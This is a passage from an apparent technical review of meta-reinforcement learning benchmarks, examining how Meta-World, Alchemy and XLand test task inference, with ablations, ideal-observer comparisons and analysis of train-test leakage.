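| Open a drawer | 1.76 | 2.90 | 4.10 | 1.62 |
| Pull a lever | 3.38 | 2.57 | 1.71 | 3.52 |
| Place on a shelf | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Sweep into a hole | 4.43 | 2.14 | 1.38 | 5.29 |
| Average | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.54 | 3.10 |

GLiBRL did well on the door and the drawer but was among the weaker agents at sweeping. ECET showed nearly the opposite pattern, and might well have come out ahead if the benchmark had held out two sweeping skills and no door. MAML, the oldest of these methods along with RL², had the best average rank, which fits McLean and colleagues' finding that the choice of algorithm matters less than one might expect.

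Average ranks can also make failing agents look good, because tied agents all receive the best of the tied positions. Five of the seven agents have the same rank, 1.43, for placing an object on a shelf, most likely because none of them ever succeeded. On ML45, GLiBRL had the best average rank, 2.32 against 2.48 for MAML, and it led on locking and unlocking doors. Six of the seven agents tied on moving an object between bins.

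For this comparison, You and Kurniawati ran MAML, RL² and VariBAD themselves but copied the scores for ECET and two other transformer agents from Shala and colleagues. On each benchmark they used the noise model that had the higher success rate, which was a simpler one for ML10 than for ML45. If they compared the noise models on the test skills, GLiBRL's scores are slightly too high.

On each split, the version of GLiBRL with the higher success rate made larger prediction errors. You and Kurniawati suggest that a successful arm touches and moves more objects, which makes what happens next harder to predict. Neither prediction error nor success rate measures how much GLiBRL gains from its estimate of the task. Running the same policy with the estimate fixed at its starting value would measure that directly.

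### Above 50% with the goal in view

*METTA*, from October 2026, reports success rates above 50% on the held-out skills of both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 percentage points higher than the agents it compares against. However, its agent sees the goal position in both tests, so the scores do not show whether it can infer that position.

In most Meta-World skills, the agent succeeds by bringing an object close to its goal. If it can see both positions, much of what it has to do in any skill is move the object to the goal. Opening a door and closing it then differ mainly in where the goal is. An agent good at moving objects to visible goals could succeed at some new skills without learning anything from the trial, and so generalise without task inference.

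The visible goal can't explain METTA's lead, because the other agents observed it too. The other agents ran with the default settings from their original software, so better tuning might narrow the gap, but 40 points is a large difference. METTA evidently learned a more transferable way of controlling the arm, a better way of recognising skills, or both.

The trial design also limits what an agent can infer. In Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 tests, every episode of a trial uses the same skill, but the object and goal positions may change between episodes. If the goal were hidden and moved each time, an agent could learn nothing about its new position from earlier episodes.

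*METTA* describes showing the goal in ML10 and ML45 as standard. But McLean and colleagues, who maintain the benchmark's software, say the goal is visible in multi-task learning and replaced by zeros in meta-RL. Other papers vary in whether they show it.

| Source | Goal in ML1 | Goal in ML10 or ML45 |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Hidden | Not specified; skill label hidden |
| McLean and colleagues | Hidden | Hidden |
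| Shala and colleagues | Hidden | Not specified; skill label hidden |
| You and Kurniawati | – | Not specified; probably hidden, as in the Meta-World+ software |
| Atamuradov | – | Listed among the observations |
| *MATE* | – | Shown |
| *METTA* | Hidden | Shown |

An agent that can't see the goal has to find it as well as master the skill, so these differences make it risky to compare scores across papers, such as METTA's 50% and the near-zero success that *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports for MetaBFM on ML45's held-out skills. The name ML10 can also refer to different setups. In *MATE*, it refers to a set of ten skills that includes sweeping into a hole, which the standard split holds out, and the skill can change from one episode to the next.

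### Switching off METTA's memory

METTA has two kinds of memory, and its developers switched off each in turn. The first works within an episode. It is a small network f whose weights M change at every step, even during testing. Each new input produces two vectors, k and v, and the network adjusts its weights to predict v from k a little better:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − η∇ ½‖f(kₜ) − vₜ‖²,

where η is the step size. The weights return to the same starting values at the beginning of each episode. The other memory works across episodes. METTA saves a summary vector at the end of each episode, and in later episodes it looks up the summaries that seem relevant. Training trials last five episodes and test trials last 25.

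Switching off the weight updates hardly changed the success rate on ML10's held-out skills, which is good evidence that the score does not depend on accumulating information step by step within an episode. *METTA* explains that the goal is visible and the agent can easily tell the skills apart, so little remains to be learned during an episode.

The agent may still infer something about the task without the updates, because it receives its last action and last reward at every step and can look up summaries of earlier episodes. It might try something in the first episode, store the result and act on it in the second. The first episode of a trial is the most informative to examine because there are no summaries yet. If the agent succeeds equally often in that episode with and without updates, that would suggest it needs almost no evidence from the trial.

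The other experiment removed the memory across episodes and kept the updates. Performance on the training skills changed little, but success on ML10's held-out skills stayed at about 30%. Information from earlier episodes therefore seems to add about 20 percentage points on new skills, equivalent to one skill out of five. This is the best evidence in *METTA* that the agent uses its history when it faces an unfamiliar skill.

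Even so, the summaries could help without identifying the skill, since combining several of them may just give the policy a steadier input. A simple running average of the summaries also improved the held-out score, which fits either explanation. One test would be to give the agent summaries from a different skill, which should lower its score if summaries help by identifying the skill. Switching off both memories together, and removing the last action and reward from the input, would show how much the agent can achieve from the current observation alone.

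The developers also replaced the changing network with two other kinds of memory, a GRU (a standard recurrent network) and Mamba (a newer one), both of which update their memory at every step. With either one, the agent still learned the training skills but did substantially worse on ML10's held-out skills. METTA's own network did well on those skills even when its weights stayed fixed, so its advantage there can hardly come from learning during the episode, the mechanism that *METTA* emphasises. The advantage may come from how the network processes each input, or the recurrent networks may have become too dependent on histories like those in training.

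*METTA* also plots the agent's internal descriptions of tasks, which cluster by skill, with new skills near related training skills. The paper takes this as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation. But an agent that memorises must still recognise which skill it faces, so its descriptions would cluster too. The descriptions also depend partly on the current observation, which contains the object and the goal, and that alone could produce the pattern.

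### When METTA has to find the goal

METTA's ML1 test depends more on the agent's memory. The agent already knows how to push from training, but the goal is hidden and the positions are new. With weight updates, the agent succeeded much more often in the first episode of a trial than without them. The version without updates improved over later episodes but had still not caught up after 25.

Neither version has any summaries in the first episode, so the early difference must come from what happens within that episode. The agent can't see the goal, but its rewards change as the puck approaches it. The updates probably help the agent work out the goal's position from those rewards. This is much stronger evidence of task inference than the better-known result on ML10, although the skill is familiar and only the goal's position is new.

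Both versions learned the training tasks well, but ML1 may have let them do so by memorisation. Each of its 50 training tasks combines a starting position for the object with a goal position. The agent sees where the object starts, so if the combinations stay fixed, it could memorise which goal goes with each starting position and push the puck there without using its rewards. That would not help with new combinations. This could be one reason why the version without updates did well in training and poorly on held-out positions, although it could instead have learned the training goals from earlier episodes. Drawing the object's position independently of the goal in every episode would remove the cue.

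METTA showed a similar effect in a seven-by-seven maze where the only reward is at a hidden goal. It trained on 100 combinations of start and goal, and another 24 were held out. Switching off the updates greatly reduced success, especially on the held-out combinations. The full agent also explored more than two transformer agents, ECET and TrMRL.

| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode |
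|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |

An overlap of 1.00 means that TrMRL visited the same cells in one episode as in the next. High overlap can be appropriate, because an agent that has found the goal should return by the same route. But TrMRL and ECET saw less of the maze than METTA and took about twice as many steps, so they were probably repeating failed searches, while METTA made better use of what it had ruled out.

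METTA has therefore succeeded on new skills with a visible goal and has inferred a hidden goal for a familiar skill, but it has not been shown to do both at once. A direct test would run METTA on ML10 with the goal hidden but fixed throughout each trial, so that the agent had to discover the goal of an unfamiliar skill and could use that goal in later episodes.

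## Alchemy: agents that score without learning the hidden structure

Nobody knows how well an ideal learner would do on Meta-World's held-out skills, so a success rate of 50% is hard to judge. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a game with rules simple enough for a computer to work out nearly the best possible play. Two powerful agents each scored about half as much as the ideal learner on this game, which is about as well as a simple program that uses potions at random.

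Each episode starts with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, along with its value. A marker on the stone shows its current value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15. The agent earns the value of each stone it drops into the cauldron.

A hidden *chemistry* determines which stones are valuable and what each potion does. It is the task in this game, and it stays fixed for a trial of ten episodes, while the stones and potions on the table are new in each episode. (Papers on Alchemy use the words the other way round, so that ten "trials" make up an "episode".)

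### What one potion can reveal

Only eight kinds of stone can occur in a given chemistry, and they form the corners of a cube. The best corner is worth 15, its three neighbours 1, the next three −1 and the opposite corner −3. Potions move stones along the edges, and each potion colour moves them in only one direction. The colours come in three pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. All of this holds in every chemistry. Four things vary:

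- the direction in which each potion colour moves stones (48 possibilities);
- which corner is the best (8);
- whether the cube lines up with size, colour and shape or sits at an angle, so that some potions change two features at once (4);
- which edges are missing, if any (109).

Multiplying these gives 167,424 chemistries.

Suppose a learner knows that the cube lines up with the features and has no missing edges, which leaves 48 × 8 = 384 chemistries. It sees a small, round, purple stone worth −1. Exactly one of those three features must be a good one, so 144 chemistries remain. The learner applies a green potion, and the stone turns blue and rises to 1. It can now deduce that

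- green turns every purple stone blue and does nothing to blue ones;
- red turns blue stones purple;
- blue is better than purple;
- the other four potion colours affect only size and shape.

Only 16 chemistries are left. If a yellow potion then makes the stone large and raises its value to 15, two are left, and they differ only in whether pink or turquoise makes stones pointy. A learner that didn't know the general rules would know only what two potions do to two particular stones. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such constraints as opportunities to discard possible causal links quickly.

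Missing edges make the deductions less certain. A green potion might work only on small stones, for example, and a potion that does nothing may be blocked or may have nothing to change. About a quarter of the chemistries the game generates have no missing edges.

### How the ideal observer plays

The ideal observer is a hand-written Bayesian program that knows all the general rules. It keeps a belief b over the possible chemistries and searches through every action and outcome up to the end of the current episode. With stones s and potions p on the table, the value of its position is

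V(s, p, b) = max over actions of [reward + Σ P(outcome | b) × V(s′, p′, b′)],

where s′, p′ and b′ are the stones, potions and belief after each outcome.

The example shows why experimenting can pay. After the green potion, the stone is worth 1 and 16 chemistries remain. A yellow potion would do nothing in half of them, raise the stone to 15 in a quarter and lower it to −1 in the other quarter. Depositing the stone immediately earns 1. Trying the yellow potion first, and then depositing the stone only if its value is positive, earns on average

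¼ × 15 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 4.25.

The potion is worth trying even before the learner counts what it would reveal about the other two stones.

The program plans only within the current episode. It never explores to benefit later episodes, so it is not quite Bayes-optimal over the whole trial. Wang and colleagues found that one episode is usually enough to rule out most chemistries, so planning further ahead would add little. An oracle that knows the chemistry from the start scores only about 4 points higher, which supports this.

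### The agents' scores

The two agents are V-MPO, which uses a transformer as its memory, and IMPALA, which uses a recurrent network. The random heuristic in the table is a hand-written program that picks a stone and dips it into random potions until the stone is worth 15, then deposits it and starts on another. When the potions run out, the program deposits any stone with a positive value.

| Player | Average score per trial |
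|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO, 3D game | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic game | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 |

V-MPO covered only about 8% of the distance from the random heuristic to the ideal observer, and IMPALA did slightly worse than the heuristic.

These scores are averages over 1,000 test trials with the agents' weights fixed. The same generator produces training and test trials, and Wang and colleagues do not describe excluding any chemistry from training. In the symbolic game, V-MPO trained on a billion trials, an average of about 6,000 per chemistry. The test therefore presents new sets of stones and potions, but probably few or no new chemistries. AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) report in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* that none of the test chemistries has a cube at an angle, so the test also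 covers a narrower range than the full game.

The agents did badly even on chemistries they had probably practised, so the missing split doesn't weaken the evidence of failure. It would matter more if an agent had scored highly, because the agent could have learned either the general rules or how to recognise thousands of individual chemistries. Either way, it would need evidence from the trial, because nothing on the table shows what the potions do.

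### Signs of a structure-blind heuristic

When Wang and colleagues watched V-MPO play the symbolic game, it seemed to dip stones more or less at random until one became valuable. They checked this impression in several ways.

The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth episode than in the first, because by then it had identified the ones it needed. V-MPO used more potions than the ideal observer in the first episode and did not cut down later. In the first episode, the ideal observer often used potions that turned out to have no effect, but by the last it used only potions that changed a stone's value. V-MPO's mix of actions in the 3D game was the same in both episodes.

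Wang and colleagues calculated how many chemistries an ideal learner would still consider possible after seeing what V-MPO saw, and found that V-MPO's actions were effective at revealing the chemistry. The agent's dipping had produced the information it needed, but it failed to use that information.

The Alchemy paper also tests whether V-MPO used one specific rule, that paired potions have opposite effects. It compares two policies that update a belief about the chemistry and look one step ahead, only one of which knows about the pairs. The policy with this knowledge better matched the ideal observer's choices, while the policy without it better matched those of V-MPO and the random heuristic. This suggests that V-MPO made no use of the pairs. It doesn't show that V-MPO reasoned like the second policy, since the random heuristic also matched that policy better and does no reasoning about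 potions.

### Ruling out vision and planning

V-MPO scored no better in the symbolic game than in the 3D game, even though the symbolic game gives the agent a list of features and lets it choose a stone and a container directly. Difficulty seeing the stones or moving its hand therefore probably doesn't explain V-MPO's failure to learn the chemistry.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the agent's problem was planning, since a stone may need several potions in the right order. When they added the true chemistry to the agent's input in the symbolic game, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's, so the agent could plan once it knew what the potions did. In another version, they supplied only the ideal observer's belief, meaning the set of chemistries still possible. The score was a little lower but still far above the original, and the agent now used fewer potions in later episodes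 and made choices consistent with knowing the pairs.

In the 3D game, the same inputs helped much less on their own, but when the agent also received the symbolic description of the table, it performed nearly as well as the ideal observer. The agent evidently had trouble connecting the chemistry to what it saw. Long action sequences can't have been the main obstacle, because the agent still had to move around and handle objects when it had the symbolic description.

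In the most informative change, V-MPO received no extra input but also had to predict, during training, how many stones on the table had each feature and how many potions there were of each colour. In the symbolic game, this alone brought its score close to the ideal observer's. These counts contain no information about the chemistry and follow directly from the observation. The original agent therefore had enough memory and information to play well, but its training had not led it to represent the table in a useful way.

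Predicting the chemistry itself helped less and gave more variable results. Wang and colleagues suspect that predicting it is about as hard as playing the game well. But in Numpad, Humplik and colleagues found that predicting a description of the hidden task was very useful, so the best prediction target seems to depend on the environment.

### How this differs from memorising tasks

Unlike a memorised solution, V-MPO's policy works about equally well in every chemistry, because the marker on each stone shows when to stop. Its generalisation gap should therefore be close to zero. An experimenter who looked only at the gap would miss the problem, which appears when the policy is compared with the ideal observer.

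Yin and colleagues' formula doesn't distinguish a policy that has memorised the training chemistries from one that only ignores its history. A policy that chooses actions from the current table alone satisfies I(a; h | o, θ) = 0, so it counts as complete memorisation even if its weights store nothing about any particular chemistry.

The usual remedies for memorisation are also unlikely to help here. A penalty on stored information would hardly affect such a simple heuristic, and more training chemistries would add little for an agent that has already seen nearly all of them. The shortcut has no advantage in Alchemy, unlike in the lever machine with a serial number. An agent that used the structure would earn almost twice as much reward in training as one that did not, but V-MPO never learned to infer the chemistry.

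### Close to the ideal observer, with help

AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a much smaller agent on a single graphics processor, and it scored within 12 points of the ideal observer. The agent combined a recurrent network with a store of past potion effects that a transformer layer could search. They also changed how the symbolic game represents potions. In the original, the agent chooses one of twelve potion slots, and a slot may hold a pink potion in one episode and an orange one in the next. In their version, the agent sees how many potions of each colour are left and chooses a colour.

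They then restored the original coding piece by piece. The last column shows the score when the agent could not save anything to its store.

| Version | Score | Score with nothing stored |
|---|---|---|
| Everything recoded | 272.9 | 168.9 |
| Original observations | 243.8 | 171.6 |
| Original observations and actions | 156.3 | 156.7 |
| Original observations, actions and store | 158.9 | 153.4 |

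With everything recoded, the agent scored 104 points lower when it could not store what potions had done, which is good evidence that it was using information from the trial. With the original actions, removing this stored information made almost no difference, and the agent's score was back at V-MPO's level.

The recoding solves part of the problem for the agent by making it explicit that potions of the same colour are interchangeable. The agent also received small penalties in training for wasted actions, and without them it scored 236.1. Its 272.9 is therefore not a score on the original benchmark. Agents can also do well with the original coding, as V-MPO did after learning to count stones and potions. Recoding and counting both make potion colours explicit, so the agents' main difficulty was probably recognising that a potion on the table was the same as one they had used before.

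Even the best version had not fully learned the rules. AlKhamissi and colleagues counted how often an agent used a potion it could have known would do nothing. For example, if red has turned a round stone pointy, there is no reason to use red on any other pointy stone. The ideal observer never made such mistakes. The trained agent made fewer than the random heuristic, but often failed to extend a known effect to other stones or to the paired colour. It did best when no edges were missing, scoring 309.9 against the ideal observer's 313.3, so an agent can evidently get most of the available score with a partial grasp of the structure.

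### Transformers on chemistries they have never seen

A later experiment did hold out chemistries. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) took 1,571 chemistries with no missing edges and kept 10% of them out of training. Their small transformer receives examples of what potions do in one chemistry and has to predict the result of another potion, without playing the game itself.

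The hardest version for a learner that doesn't use the hidden structure leaves one pair of potions out of the examples. This splits the cube into two separate squares, and the transformer has to infer, rather than look up, which corner of one square connects to which corner of the other. In the runs that Saha and colleagues analysed, the transformer learned to do this almost perfectly.

It learned in stages. To get the answer right, it must name one of the eight stones in the chemistry (A), choose the correct square (B) and pick the exact stone (C). Overall accuracy is the product

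P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The transformer learned A first. It then learned to pick the right stone within the correct square before it could tell which square was correct. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the transformer initially guessing a stone's neighbours, since a stone's value narrows down which stones those can be. Two of a stone's three neighbours lie in its own square, which is the wrong one, so for a while the transformer chose the correct square less often than chance. It stopped relying on this heuristic with more training, whereas V-MPO kept using its own.

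These results show that a small transformer can learn Alchemy's regularities and apply them to new chemistries, but not that it would do so as an agent. The transformer received well-chosen examples and a correct answer for every prediction, while V-MPO had to generate its own evidence and learn from rewards alone. The transformer also failed to reach the later stages under some training settings.

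Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, studied how agents gather evidence separately from how they use it. In their simplified Alchemy, the agent can try any potion on any stone, and is judged by how well a model can predict further potion effects from the data collected. Rewarding the agent for surprising results worked well as long as potions were reliable. When one kind of stone in each trial gave random results, the agent rewarded for surprise collected less useful data than random choices did. Rewarding observations that improved later predictions worked in both cases. Better exploration would not have been enough for V-MPO, which already had the evidence it needed.

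### Language models

Language models have not been trained on Alchemy's rewards, so they have to rely on general reasoning. In a revised version of *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested four models on a text version of the game with missing edges, using ten trials per condition. Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, to a lesser extent, o4-mini beat the random heuristic, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not clearly do so. None of the four improved significantly from the first episode to the last five, in Gemini's case because it already did well in the first.

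Telling the models some of the general rules, including the potion pairs, greatly raised the scores of the three weaker models and slightly raised Gemini's. Asking each model to write a summary after every episode raised all four scores, though by less, and every model except o4-mini then improved significantly during the trial. As with V-MPO, much of the difficulty was in working out the structure from experience.

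Sawyer and colleagues also changed the chemistry without warning after ten episodes. Gemini and Claude recovered fully when given summaries and some of the rules, but their scores collapsed without that help. An ideal observer that assumed a fixed chemistry would also struggle, because the new results would soon contradict every chemistry it still considered possible.

A sample trial shows how a model can do well without learning one of the rules. Gemini saw turquoise enlarge small purple stones and pink do nothing to one. The potion pairs imply that pink shrinks large purple stones, but Gemini's summary after the fifth episode still listed pink as having no effect. The mistake had little effect on its score, because large stones were more valuable and Gemini had no reason to shrink them.

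These models are hard to place precisely against the ideal observer because Sawyer and colleagues plot scores as a fraction of the oracle's and leave the ideal observer out. In Wang and colleagues' results, the ideal observer reached about 99% of the oracle's score and the random heuristic about 51%, so the best language models were between those two scores. Those models are several generations old, and current ones may well do much better. On the original symbolic game, the best result for an agent without extra information at test time is still V-MPO's near-ideal score after it learned to count stones and potions.

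## XLand: generated rules and millions of training tasks

Alchemy's 167,424 chemistries all follow one template, with eight kinds of stone and three pairs of potions. DeepMind's XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds, varies the template as well. A program generates each task's goal, its objects and the rules for turning objects into other objects, so an agent can assume much less about a new task.

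*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced the first version of XLand, in which agents had to succeed at new games without practising them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues added hidden rules, partly inspired by Alchemy, and trained an agent to improve over repeated attempts.

### One rule set, worked through

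A *production rule* has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and the new ones appear. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, rebuilt this system on a flat grid and illustrate it with a small task:

- **Goal:** get a red circle next to a green circle.
- **Useful rule:** a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns into a red circle, and the square disappears.
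- **Dead end:** putting the purple square next to a yellow circle makes the task unsolvable until the next episode.

There is no red circle at the start, and the agent knows neither the goal nor the rules. Suppose the only objects are the pyramid, the square and the two circles, and the agent has time to put every pair together. Of the six pairs, one makes the red circle, one ruins the episode and four do nothing. An agent that tries pairs in random order finds the useful pair before the dead end half the time. When it does, it has a red, a green and a yellow circle, and can safely try pairs until it gets the reward.

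Its chance of success in the first episode is therefore 50%. In the second episode, an agent that remembers the first always succeeds, because it knows either the solution or the pair to avoid, while an agent without memory stays at 50%. Nikulin and colleagues limit the length of each episode so that agents can't try everything in each one, which makes memory even more valuable.

The generator builds such tasks backwards from a goal. It adds rules that produce the objects the goal requires, then rules that produce the objects those rules require. Only the objects at the start of this chain go into the world. The generator also adds distractor objects and dead-end rules, which penalise an agent that triggers every rule it can.

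In XLand, the agent always receives the goal in coded form, while the rules may be visible, partly hidden or fully hidden. In the main XLand-MiniGrid experiments, both the goal and the rules are hidden.

### The Adaptive Agent's training pool

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, adapts through its memory, as RL² does, but its memory is a large transformer. A training trial consisted of one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each. (Bauer and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

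The generator can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. Bauer and colleagues sampled a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds (layouts of terrain and objects) with 500,000 games (goals with their rules).

AdA trained on less than 0.2% of this pool. It trained for 100 billion steps in episodes of at least 75 steps, so it played at most 1.3 billion episodes, and it spent 30 episodes on a task each time it selected one. The pool's size of 25 billion tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much AdA could have memorised. The numbers of separate worlds and games are more informative, because those recurred throughout training.

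For the main test, Bauer and colleagues drew 1,000 tasks from the same generator. They used world layouts absent from training and rejected any game whose goal and rules exactly matched a training game's. They also wrote 58 probe tasks by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. In one, called "Push, don't lift", hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, although most training tasks require lifting.

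Four of the probe tasks control for task leakage. They have the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, so an agent can't tell from its first observation which of the four it is in. One needs a single rule, another needs three rules in sequence, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends.

Bauer and colleagues chose the settings for their best agent by its performance on the hand-written single-player probe tasks. Those tasks therefore served as validation tasks, so the 1,000 generated tasks are the cleaner test.

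### Improvement over repeated episodes

Bauer and colleagues score AdA by dividing its reward in the last episode of a trial by the best reward of a copy that had extra training on the test tasks. A score of 1 means AdA did as well as that copy, which may be far from optimal.

AdA scored higher with more episodes on over 80% of the generated test tasks. It gained most between one episode and two, and kept improving up to 13 episodes, about twice as many as in training, before it stopped improving. A version with a longer memory, trained on up to 24 episodes, could keep improving for more than half an hour.

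One hundred people also played the 30 single-player probe tasks after practising on 23 others. Their median score rose with the number of episodes at a similar rate to AdA's, though some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to push others together, a situation that rarely occurs in XLand. It also solved a fiddly object-handling task that the human players could not.

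The improvement shows that AdA used evidence from the trial, but not all of that evidence was about the rules. Every episode in a trial started with the same objects in the same places, and only the direction the agent faced changed. AdA could therefore improve in later episodes by remembering where objects were. In a probe task where combining one pair of objects helped and combining another ruined the attempt, AdA tried different combinations at first and later collected the right objects more directly. It seems to have both inferred the rules and learned the layout. Moving the objects between episodes while keeping the rules fixed would separate rule inference from memory of the layout, and XLand-MiniGrid does this by default.

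AdA also received the number of episodes remaining, but apparently did not use it. Its score in the first episode was the same whether that was the only episode or the first of eight. A Bayes-optimal agent might give up some early reward to explore when seven more episodes remain. Bauer and colleagues suggest that doing so may not increase total reward in XLand, or that their training discouraged it by rewarding every episode and discounting later rewards.

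### Pool size, model size and curriculum

Bauer and colleagues varied several parts of the training and compared scores on held-out tasks.

| What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task pool | 4,000 worlds × 50,000 games, or 50,000 × 500,000 | The larger pool was better, especially for the larger of two models |
| Model size | 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters | Larger models were better, especially with more episodes |
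| Curriculum | Random tasks, or tasks selected for difficulty | Both selection methods were much better than random choice |
| Variety of worlds | One empty room or 4,000 worlds, each with 50,000 games | Beyond about 42 million parameters, larger models did worse in the empty room but better in varied worlds |

The smaller pool contained 200 million tasks and the larger one 25 billion. Each agent in this experiment trained for only 25 billion steps so, by the same calculation as before, it selected at most 11 million tasks. Even in the smaller pool, it probably seldom met the same combination of world and game twice. The larger pool must have helped because individual worlds and games repeated less often. It had 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games, and the experiment does not show which increase mattered. ColorGrid separates these effects by varying layouts and rewards independently.

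Bauer and colleagues suspect that large models overfit the smaller pool. Scores on the training tasks would help test this, but the comparison includes only test scores. Each condition also had only one training run, and both agents began by imitating a teacher trained on the smaller pool.

The curriculum results also suggest that the number of tasks is a poor measure of useful variety, because most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. One selection method kept a task only if the agent's scores varied and the agent neither succeeded too often nor behaved just like a policy that did nothing. AdA used the other method, which maintained an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent predicted future reward poorly in the last episode. The archive changed as the agent learned, and its tasks gradually became more complex.

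Large models also needed a teacher early in training. Without one, the model with 265 million transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. When Bauer and colleagues held total computation fixed, the best size was about 57 million parameters.

AdA is now a landmark, and Hoppmann and Scholz organise their survey around the path that led to it. Few researchers could have repeated the experiment, because it took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips and DeepMind had not released the environment. XLand-MiniGrid, released later in 2023, runs millions of steps per second on one graphics processor, and much of the later work on generated rules uses it. *XLand-100B* (2024), for example, provides a large dataset of behaviour recorded in it.

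### Loading and dividing numbered rule sets

In XLand-MiniGrid, a *rule set* consists of a goal, the production rules and the starting objects. Nikulin and colleagues generated four benchmarks of a million rule sets each, called trivial, small, medium and high. They also generated versions of medium and high with three million. The trivial benchmark has no production rules, so the agent only has to discover the goal. Small, medium and high have chains up to one, two and three rules deep, respectively, with dead-end rules added.

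The rule sets in a benchmark are numbered from zero, and the number is the task identifier. The software's download page, PyPI's *XLand-MiniGrid*, shows how to use it:

1. `load_benchmark("trivial-1m")` loads the million rule sets.
2. `get_ruleset` returns the rule set with a given number, and `sample_ruleset` draws one at random.
3. `shuffle` puts the rule sets in a random order determined by a key.
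4. `split(prop=0.8)` cuts the shuffled list in two, giving 800,000 rule sets for training and 200,000 for testing.

The 80:20 ratio is only an example. Two studies can both use it and still have different test tasks if their keys differ, so experiment reports should include the key. Researchers must also draw training tasks from the first part of the list, because calling `sample_ruleset` on the undivided benchmark would bring held-out tasks into training.

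Researchers can also use the same software to hold out maps instead of tasks. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses 64 maps for training, 32 for validation and 64 for testing. In one of its tasks, the agent must always pick up a red ball and ignore a green key. The test changes the positions of the objects and walls but keeps the same goal, so an agent can store the goal in its weights and still succeed. A good score on this task is evidence that the agent can navigate new maps, but not that it can infer a hidden goal.

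*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) keeps rule sets but changes the default so that every episode of a trial starts from the same state. An agent can then improve by remembering positions as well as rules, as with AdA.

### The baselines and their gaps

Nikulin and colleagues trained RL² on each benchmark for 10 billion steps, on a 13×13 grid with four rooms. They tested it on 4,096 tasks with 25 episodes each. They recommend judging agents by the 20th percentile, the score that an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of tasks, because easy tasks dominate the average. RL² was far from optimal, particularly by this measure. It was still far from optimal when trained for a trillion steps on the high benchmark.

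These results measure how hard the benchmarks are to learn. Nikulin and colleagues don't say they excluded the 4,096 tasks from training, and they report no RL² score for a random 80:20 split. Two other experiments held out tasks from training.

| Held out | Agent | Training tasks | Test tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rule sets from the medium benchmark | Receives the goal and rules | 65,536 | 1,024 | Solves simple new tasks, but 20th percentile near zero |
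| Whole goal types, in each benchmark | RL², receives neither | About 300,000 | 4,096 | Large gap on all four benchmarks |

The first agent had nothing to infer, since it received a description of each task. It still failed on many new tasks, so hidden information can't be the only source of difficulty. The agent also has to understand combinations of rules and carry out long sequences of actions.

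For the second experiment, Nikulin and colleagues trained on only three goal types: holding an object, standing next to an object, and putting two objects next to each other. They tested on all the other types, such as standing on a particular cell or putting one object directly above another. They chose this split to make the test tasks more novel than a random split would.

A narrow prior kept agents from finding goals in Lee and Chung's gridworld, and it could cause failure here too. Suppose the goal is to put a ball directly above a key. An agent trained on the three familiar goal types puts the ball to the left of the key and receives no reward. In training, this always meant that the pair was wrong, so the agent reasonably gives up on the correct pair. On the trivial benchmark, the agent has never seen direction matter. The other benchmarks do include production rules that depend on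 direction, because only goals were held out, but a gap remained there too.

Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of the new goals. Putting an object on one unmarked cell of a large grid is harder than picking it up, even for an agent with practice. Training a second agent on all goal types and scoring it on the same 4,096 tasks would show how much of the gap is due to difficulty. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the exact sequence of subgoals for every task can be computed from the simulator's rules, so an oracle is also possible.

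### Near-duplicates across a random split

The XLand-MiniGrid generator removes repeated rule sets, but two that differ in a single distractor count as different tasks. They receive different numbers, and a random split may put one in training and the other in the test. If a test task has m near-duplicates elsewhere in the benchmark, an 80:20 split leaves at least one in training with probability

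1 − 0.2ᵐ,

which is 80% for one near-duplicate, 96% for two and 99.2% for three.

Near-duplicates must be very common in the trivial benchmark. Its objects come in ten colours and seven shapes, so there are only 70 possible goals of the form "hold this object". The three goal types that Nikulin and colleagues kept for training make up about 300,000 of the million rule sets. If a third of these are holding goals, each of the 70 goals would appear in about 1,400 rule sets that differ only in their three distractor objects. A random split would put about 1,100 of these in training and 300 in the test, so none of the holding goals in the 200,000 test rule sets would be new.

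The agent still has to infer which goal applies. A blue key is the target in some rule sets and a distractor in many others, so the agent can't identify the goal just by seeing one. Such a test can therefore measure task inference, but only among goals the agent already knows.

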